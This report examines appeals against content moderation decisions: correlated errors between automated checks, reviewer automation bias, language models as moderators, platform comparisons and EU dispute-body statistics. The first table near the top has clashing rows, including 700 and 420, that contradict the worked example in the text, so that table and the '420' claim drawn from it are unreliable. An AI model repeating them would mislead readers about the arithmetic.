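Suppose users appeal 1,000 removals, of which 300 were wrong, and a second check restores 80 percent of the wrongly removed posts and 10 percent of the rightly removed ones. It restores 310 posts, of which 240 were wrongly removed and 70 rightly removed, and leaves 60 wrongly removed posts down.

Now suppose the second model makes the same mistake as the first in half of the 300 wrong cases and never restores those posts. It restores 80 percent of the other 150, which is 120, along with the same 70 posts that broke the rules. The number of restored posts falls to 190, and 180 wrongly removed posts stay down, three times as many as before.

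The platform would publish a reversal rate of 31 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. As the table shows, readers cannot tell from either rate whether the two models share mistakes.

| Second check | Wrong removals among 1,000 appeals | Posts restored | Wrong removals left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own mistakes | 300 | 310 | 60 |
| Shares half of the first model's mistakes | 700 | 310 | 420 |
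| Makes its own mistakes | 129 | 190 | 26 |
| Shares half of the first model's mistakes | 300 | 190 | 180 |

A rate of 31 percent could thus leave 60 people with a wrongful removal, or 420.

Adding a third check of the same kind would not solve the problem. If each check makes its own mistakes, a third one reduces the 60 remaining errors to 12. If all the checks misjudge the same 150 posts, it reduces the 180 errors only to 156, because none of them restores those posts. In both cases, it also restores another 63 posts that broke the rules.

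An audit can also miss the problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper by Meta employees, points out that the software, appeal reviewers and auditors may all misread a policy in the same way. The audit then overstates the software's accuracy while fewer appeals succeed, so the two measures seem to confirm each other. The paper suggests using more varied evaluators and fresh test cases, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

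### How often models make the same mistakes

Large language models share many mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A more accurate appeals model may therefore be less independent of the model that made the original decision.

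Having several models vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the others outvoted it too often.

These percentages don't apply directly to the example of 1,000 appeals, because a moderation decision often has only two possible outcomes, and two models that both get such a decision wrong always give the same wrong answer. The relevant figure is how often both models are wrong about the same posts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, though for forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

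If the same is true of moderation, a second person would be more likely than a second language model to catch a mistake, even if both were equally accurate on average. A platform could test this by giving both the same removals that experienced staff had found wrong.

### People who see the first decision

Two people can also make the same mistake, as Meta's reviewers did with the wampum belt. They may be following the same bad instructions, or the second may defer to the first. Suppose reviewers are as accurate as the independent check when they judge for themselves, but accept the first decision without thinking in half of all cases. They would restore 120 wrongly removed posts and 35 rightly removed ones. That leaves 180 errors, as many as when the two models share half their mistakes.

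*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the best evidence here on how strongly a suggestion can sway people. The researchers recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community discussions, including 200 from New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

For the New York excerpts, workers who saw no suggestions chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. Workers who saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4 also looked more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. In the same way, a platform that shows appeal reviewers the software's decision will probably overestimate how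 often the software is right.

The task resembles moderation because people have to interpret what someone meant. But there was often no clearly correct label, so the experiment shows that the suggestions influenced people, but not whether people made more mistakes as a result. Trained moderators might also be harder to sway than online workers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An appeals system could therefore discourage reviewers from restoring posts if it asks them for a written justification only when they do so.

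Experts seem to resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases. It was not more frequent under time pressure, but there were so few instances that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Time pressure did seem to make the bias more severe, which is worrying for moderators who have 20 seconds per item.

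*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, found no evidence that academic reviewers were anchored to their first assessment of a paper. The paper cautions that the experiment may not have reproduced the conditions of a real conference. Even so, sending an appeal back to the original moderator might work better than expected if the moderator gets new information.

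### Blind second review

In a blind second review, the reviewer judges the post without seeing the first decision or the software's score. This keeps the reviewer from deferring to either, but it doesn't correct bad instructions. Meta was already hiding the first decision when its second reviewer misjudged the wampum belt post.

Blind review may add little time when the post is short. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers without suggestions spent 54 seconds on a New York excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions, who also had to answer an extra question, spent between 66 and 79. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) timed a reviewer who assessed 60 AI-generated video ads. The median review took 3.0 minutes with the software's findings visible and 2.3 minutes with them hidden. But the findings were hidden in the second round, when the reviewer had already seen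 the ads, so familiarity may explain the difference.

Blind review works poorly for long videos. If YouTube hid the moment that led to a strike, the reviewer might have to watch for two hours to find it. Blind review also works poorly when an account was banned over a suspected link to another account, because the reviewer would have nothing to assess.

A user's explanation can also reveal the first decision to the reviewer, as when someone writes "this was a joke and I wasn't threatening anyone." To limit this effect, the platform could have the reviewer judge the post alone and record an answer, then read the explanation and the original decision and revise the answer if necessary. This would take a little longer but would show the platform how often users' explanations change the reviewer's answer.

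Reviewers can also guess the first decision if every post in their queue is an appeal against a removal. Mixing in new reports would prevent this with almost no extra work, since someone has to review those reports anyway.

Hiding the first decision may be worthwhile for automated reviewers too. *Hate Personified* (2024) gave two older language models posts together with invented figures for how many people had voted each post hateful, and warned that wrong figures could lead a model to misclassify a post. A platform takes a similar risk when it passes the first model's score to a second model.

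### Language models as moderators

Recent studies give little reason to trust language models with appeals that depend on context, though many of the models they tested are no longer current. Chance and Chang tested eight systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose models including GPT-4o, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, for example to express pride.

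The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included detailed definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities.

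Adding definitions to the prompt moved four systems closer to the human judgments and made two others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, but it became more lenient towards insults as well as reclaimed uses. A change like that would restore more of both on appeal.

The models also had to classify how each slur was being used, choosing from eight options that included sarcasm and quotation. Definitions helped most models on average but hindered WildChat, which then used only three of the options. These results are only indirect evidence about satire and news reporting, since all the posts contained slurs.

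The human judges assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to. A moderator usually doesn't know that. The author could say so in an appeal, but the platform would have to decide whether to believe it.

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 24,000 moderation cases from Reddit, half ending in removal and half in approval. Each model saw the comment and the community's description and rules. The best, Llama 70B, had an F1 score of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. It scored 0.59 where a human had overruled a bot and 0.51 where humans had disagreed with each other.

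The cases where a human overruled a bot most resemble appeals against automated removals, and on those the model did only slightly better than guessing. But the study treats the last moderator's decision as correct, and when moderators disagree, the last one may be wrong. Many of the comments were also reviewed because of the whole surrounding conversation, which was not available to a model given only a single comment.

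Meta's own tests are much more favourable. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that in one category, adult sexual solicitation, its newer systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. These are early results for first decisions, and appealed removals are likely to be harder to judge. A system that makes few mistakes overall could still fail to recognise those it does make. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* says that much is still unknown about the limits of these models and urges Meta to share its test results.

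Average accuracy can also hide poor results in some languages. In its 2024 paper on automation, the Oversight Board questioned whether a model trained mainly on machine-translated English could understand humour in Amharic, which tens of millions of Ethiopians speak. It asked companies not to rely on English tests, or on combined tests in which English dominates. A model that is right on 95 percent of English posts and 60 percent of Amharic ones would still be right on about 93 percent of posts overall in a test that is 95 percent English and 5 percent Amharic.

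### For and against automated appeals

Automation's most obvious advantage is speed. A shop that loses its account on Friday could have it back within minutes instead of missing a weekend's sales. A quick rejection is much less useful, especially if it ends the process. A platform could therefore let software grant appeals but not reject them.

In the example where the models share half their mistakes, software would restore 190 posts immediately and people would review the other 810. If reviewers corrected 80 percent of the 180 remaining wrong removals, 36 would be left. They would have 19 percent less work than if they handled every appeal. But 70 posts that broke the rules would come back without anyone checking them, which might be acceptable for spam but not for terrorist propaganda. In the EU, a strict reading of Article 20 would require a person to be involved even in successful appeals.

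Software is also more consistent than people. In the Reddit logs, about one in seven moderation actions belonged to a case where moderators had disagreed. But Chance and Chang found large differences between AI systems, so the treatment of a post could depend on which one a platform uses. Consistency is less useful on appeal than in first decisions. If one tired moderator removes a harmless post, the next will probably restore it, whereas software that wrongly flags a phrase will reject every appeal about it. Engineers who find the mistake, however, can correct it for everyone at once.

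A third argument for automation is that it spares people from looking at disturbing material. Meta says AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. That is a good reason to automate some appeals over gore or abuse, but it hardly applies to spam, restricted goods and intellectual property, which together made up nearly a third of Facebook's EU appeals over removed content in early 2025.

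Critics say software cannot do what an appeal requires. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, intention and a community's values, all of which change, while AI can draw only on the past. Defenders of automation can reply that commercial moderators seldom get to deliberate about values either, because they apply detailed rules under time pressure. This is true of many human reviews, but it is also a reason to give reviewers more time and let them apply exceptions.

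Some researchers hope to make automated review more like a hearing. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent argues that a post broke the rules, another defends it and a third decides. It cites research showing that this improves decisions on ambiguous content. The defender might raise an exception that was missed in the first decision, but if all three agents run on the same model, they may misunderstand the post in the same way.

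*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) instead aims to predict when a language model is likely to be wrong and send those cases to people. This could direct scarce reviewers to the appeals that most need them, though the platform would still need random checks to catch cases where the model is confident but wrong.

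## How the systems compare

Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X all say humans take part in appeals, but none publishes how many appeals humans decide. The table shows the main rules and the evidence about who decides. Where a platform's own deadline is unknown, the table lists "EU minimum", meaning the six months that the DSA guarantees.

| | Meta: posts | Meta: accounts | YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
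| Attempts | 1 (2022), then possibly the Oversight Board | 1 in reported cases | 1 per removal, strike or termination | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deadline | EU minimum | EU minimum | 1 year; 6 months for strikes | EU minimum | EU minimum |
| Room for the user's explanation | In some appeals; text box and 3 files coming in the EU | In some appeals; same EU changes | Yes, for terminations | In many cases | Yes (2024) |
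| Who decides, according to the platform | People "where necessary" (2024) | People have the final say (2026) | People, for "content decisions"; support staff said the same of terminations | Moderators (US, 2026); "may be sent to moderators" (EU, 2023) | Moderators work on appeals; share unknown |
| Independent evidence of who decides | Oversight Board: people decided some, software rejected one and closed another | One ban reportedly confirmed by a moderator; users report rejections within minutes | Users report rejections within minutes | None | None |
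| Median time in the EU | 0.9 hours, combined with accounts (early 2025) | 0.9 hours, combined with posts (early 2025) | Under a day (early 2025) | Under 5 hours (late 2023) | Suspensions: under an hour in nearly every country. Posts: under an hour to over two weeks (2024) |
| Does a successful appeal correct the system? | Sometimes, for matching banks; otherwise unknown | Unknown; Meta banned one restored user again | Unknown; YouTube terminated some restored channels again | Unknown | Unknown |

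The best evidence of software rejecting appeals is about Meta, because the Oversight Board can ask Meta how it handled a particular case. No comparable body questions YouTube, TikTok or X. If TikTok's software rejected an appeal as Meta's did with the Al-Shifa video, the public would probably never hear of it. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Meta automates more appeals than the others do.

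### Posts and accounts

People who lose an account usually have more at stake than people who lose a post, but Meta gives them fewer chances to appeal. They get one appeal and cannot take the case to the Oversight Board. YouTube treats the two more equally. Whether it removes a video or a channel, the owner gets one appeal and has a year to file it.

Meta promises human review more firmly for accounts than for posts, while YouTube's promise clearly covers videos but may not cover channels. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* reports that Meta did not answer when asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of account appeals, or how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also judged the appeal.

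X decided appeals over accounts much faster than appeals over posts, even though a reviewer may have to look through years of posts to judge an account. This is probably because most suspended accounts are spam, so the fast median is weak evidence of how X treats the real people in the same queue.

The two kinds of appeal also need different evidence. Someone defending a joke needs room to explain it, while someone locked out of a business page may need to prove ownership. Until now, Meta's EU users could not attach documents for that purpose, according to Stroebele Romero. The commitments that the European Commission made binding should change this by the end of March 2027.

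### Routes outside the queue

Publicity has led both Meta and YouTube to restore accounts after normal appeals failed. taz describes two German creators, one with about 390,000 Instagram followers and the other with more than 820,000, whose appeals Meta rejected. Meta restored both accounts after public pressure. Bellesa, an American sex toy maker, also lost its appeal, and Meta has kept its account disabled.

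Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored told taz that a first ban may be a mistake, but that she sees intent when a platform refuses to restore the account on appeal. That inference is fair only if a person reconsidered the case. Taz also reports that Meta says it checks appeals automatically, so a rejection may be software repeating its own mistake.

Paying for support has worked less well than publicity. Ann Austin, who founded the Hamburg-based artists' platform PRAZZLE Arts, lost its Instagram page. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* reports that she bought Meta Verified subscriptions for both Instagram and Facebook to reach a person. She reached someone once, but they could not help her. Meta permanently disabled the account after a few months.

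The likely difference is that a press office can get a case to someone with the authority to reverse the decision, while a support agent perhaps cannot. This is unfair to users without an audience, who may have equally good cases. Platforms could show the scale of the problem by publishing how many decisions they reverse after telling the user the matter is closed, and how each case came back to their attention.

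### Where the platforms really differ

Some of the differences in the table come from what the companies chose to disclose, or from comparing figures from different years. TikTok's median is from 2023 and Meta's is from 2025, so comparing them doesn't establish that Meta is five times as fast. Reversal rates are also a poor way to rank the platforms, because each company receives a different mix of appeals.

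The systems differ in YouTube's longer deadline and Meta's procedure for suspending bad entries in its matching banks, but the largest measured difference is in how platforms respond when an outside body rules on a dispute. Under Article 21 of the DSA, users usually pay nothing to bring a dispute. The platform pays a fee and must cooperate in good faith, but the ruling does not bind it.

Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, and Meta in about 13 percent. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69 percent of the time, compared with less than 7 percent for Meta.

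Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so both groups benefit if platforms take these bodies seriously. The gap is still too wide to dismiss, though part of it could come from rulings that User Rights made without seeing the disputed content. Meta has less reason to follow a ruling that does not address the merits.

### What outside bodies decide

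Outside rulings are a rough check on internal appeals because someone with no stake in the first decision reviews the same post. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust.

When a dispute falls within its remit, the Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks the decision against the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision for the user without judging the merits.

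Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The table shows how it decided them. The default figures for individual types of dispute are approximate, and the one for accounts is estimated from the Centre's other totals.

| Type of dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Share against the platform | Decided by default |
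|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Content left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 disputes about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 3 percent of those. Outside review has therefore produced almost no evidence about the decisions users most want to contest.

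The 59 percent mostly reflects disputes over harmful content that platforms left up. Disputes over hate speech left up account for 1,433 of the 2,907 reviewed decisions, nearly half. The 52 percent is more relevant to someone appealing the removal of their own post.

Two careful reviewers can disagree about a post, so a ruling against a platform doesn't always mean that its reviewer misread a rule. For example, Appeals Centre Europe's previous report describes a Facebook post that told non-binary people to see a psychiatrist. Meta had checked the post and decided that it broke no rule. The Centre recommended removing it, based on the rationale behind Meta's hate speech rule and on the company's general principles.

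User Rights' procedure gives a clearer sign of failed appeals, because it starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting the platform to reverse its decision. Platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases, according to Eder and colleagues, though the rate ranged from about 2 percent for one platform to more than half for another. A company that reverses its decision at this stage may never have considered the user's explanation before. But the user may also have added something new, or the company may have decided that the post was not worth arguing over.

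### Why a rate of 85 percent is misleading

Maynard calculates that outside bodies ruled against the largest platforms in 85.5 percent of the disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. This figure includes default decisions, so it is not an error rate for internal appeals.

Let *d* be the share of disputes decided by default and *r* the share of reviewed disputes that go against the platform. Since nearly every default favours the user, the overall rate is

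d + (1 − d)r.

At Appeals Centre Europe, 72 percent of cases were defaults, which count as decisions against the platform. The Centre also ruled against the platform in 59 percent of the disputes it reviewed, bringing the overall rate of decisions against platforms to 88 percent. That rate would still have been 72 percent if the Centre had agreed with the platform in every case it reviewed. Maynard's data does not separate defaults from other rulings, but if 59 percent of reviewed disputes went against the platforms everywhere, defaults in about 65 percent of cases would produce his figure.

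User Rights' figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. It found against the platform in 84.4 percent of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those where it examined the substance. Where disputes involved restricted content that it expected the platform to supply, it had to decide 66 percent of them with information missing.

Defaults also distort comparisons over time. The European Commission reports that outside bodies overturned 52 percent of closed cases in the first half of 2025. The increase to 85 percent in six months is more likely due to default decisions, which Appeals Centre Europe began issuing in large numbers in August 2025, than to a sudden collapse in moderation. The centre made 818 decisions that month, more than half of its total for the first eight months of the year.

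The effect is strongest for suspended accounts. In the period to August 2025, the Centre ruled against the platform in more than 90 percent of suspension cases, many by default, according to its report. Among the cases it has since been able to review, the share is 35 percent.

### Why platforms send nothing

Platforms often tell the Centre that they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed were enough to identify it. Sometimes they send other material instead, such as the short biography on the user's profile, which is little use for judging a ban. The Centre disagrees with some platforms' argument that suspensions for repeatedly posting violating content fall outside Article 21.

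In 2025 YouTube gave a different reason, telling Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data and that YouTube would share nothing without a GDPR-compliant agreement (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025). Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, called this misleading in an interview for Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (2025). He said Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed such agreements in far less time than the year he had spent talking to YouTube.

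YouTube has since signed one and sent its first content, so the privacy problem was evidently solvable. YouTube still maintains that the DSA does not cover comments.

Hughes attributes the failures to find content to the platforms' tools. Eder and colleagues also note that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision from beginning to end. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Poor tools are a plausible explanation, but if Meta cannot find the post behind a ban, it is unclear what its reviewer looked at during the internal appeal.

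There may be an innocent explanation. The reviewer might have seen the post in a moderation tool that the staff who answer dispute bodies cannot search, or Meta might have deleted the account's data before the dispute arrived. A ban for suspicious behaviour may not involve an offending post. Even so, a platform that keeps no retrievable record of what its reviewer saw cannot show that the review was sound.

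The missing files alone do not prove that platforms are breaking the law. Courthouse News reports that Hughes stopped short of calling the platforms systematically non-compliant.

### Who takes a dispute outside

Very few users take disputes to these outside bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal appeals with a known outcome. Users have to know that the option exists, and Hughes believes that the way platforms advertise it is the main reason some generate far more disputes than others. Persistent users with strong cases are probably overrepresented.

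Organisations also submit disputes in bulk. Three groups that campaign against hate speech or promote diversity in the media brought more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed, and it ruled against the platform in 68 percent of them. The groups were looking for content that moderation had missed, partly to gather evidence of wider problems. Without their cases, the share of rulings against platforms in disputes over content left up would fall from 63 percent to a little under 60.

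The Centre does not accept cases about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts or impersonation, so its reviewers never see some of the most disputed bans. Many of the Meta users wrongly accused of child exploitation, for example, could not use it.

The platforms' choice of what to send may skew the results further. If Meta and TikTok find the content most easily when an account posted something plainly forbidden, the 35 percent understates how often suspensions are wrong. The Centre also asks only for the last post before the ban, which may be a poor basis for judging a ban that followed ten strikes.

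Some outside rulings involve cases where the platform never decided an internal appeal. The Centre expects users to complain to the platform first, but it accepts cases where the platform did not reply in time. The DSA lets users go straight to a dispute body. Before these rulings could be used to test internal appeals, a dispute body would need to record whether the platform had already rejected an appeal and report those cases separately.

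### How to recognise a genuine reconsideration

The platform's own log of an appeal would be the most direct evidence that a person took part in it. The log should also show whether the user's explanation was on the reviewer's screen.

The European Commission can demand such records from the largest platforms, and those platforms' annual auditors are entitled to the data they need. A court may also be able to order disclosure. taz reports that Repro Uncensored and a coalition of Dutch organisations, including Bits of Freedom and COC Netherlands, have begun legal action against Meta under the DSA. Their demands include human review. Individual users can request their own data under the GDPR, though a platform may withhold details of how it detects violations.

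Logs would also provide handling times, but an average could hide rejections made too quickly for anyone to have read the appeal. If 40 percent of rejections took two seconds and the rest took 65, the average would be about 40 seconds. Platforms could publish the full range of times for posts and accounts separately, and auditors could check it against the logs. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request data for studies of systemic risks, which might include failing appeals. Moderators can describe their own targets, as TikTok workers in London have, but they cannot supply company-wide figures.

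Measuring how often platforms wrongly reject appeals requires a blind re-review of randomly chosen rejections, because logs and handling times don't show whether a decision was right. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of wrongful rejections to within about three percentage points. At five minutes per case, one reviewer would need about 83 hours.

A platform could do this at any time, and an auditor or regulator could ask for the sample. Dispute bodies would be well placed to judge it because their staff already know the platforms' rules. Unlike the cases users bring them, the sample would be random. If software's rejections were upheld as often as those made by people, the practical case for human review would be weaker, whatever Article 20 requires.

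Users also have evidence in the appeals they wrote and the replies they received. If a creator writes, "I have never owned the channel you linked to mine," a reply that only restates the policy on ban evasion does not answer the claim. Campaign groups could collect these exchanges with users' permission, and dispute bodies could ask for them in every case.

A reply that addresses the user's point is weaker evidence than it used to be that the point was considered, because a language model can write one even if the point didn't affect the decision. An auditor could test for this by submitting two versions of an old appeal, identical except that only one explains that a violent photo came from a news report. If both are rejected for the same reasons, the explanation probably made no difference.
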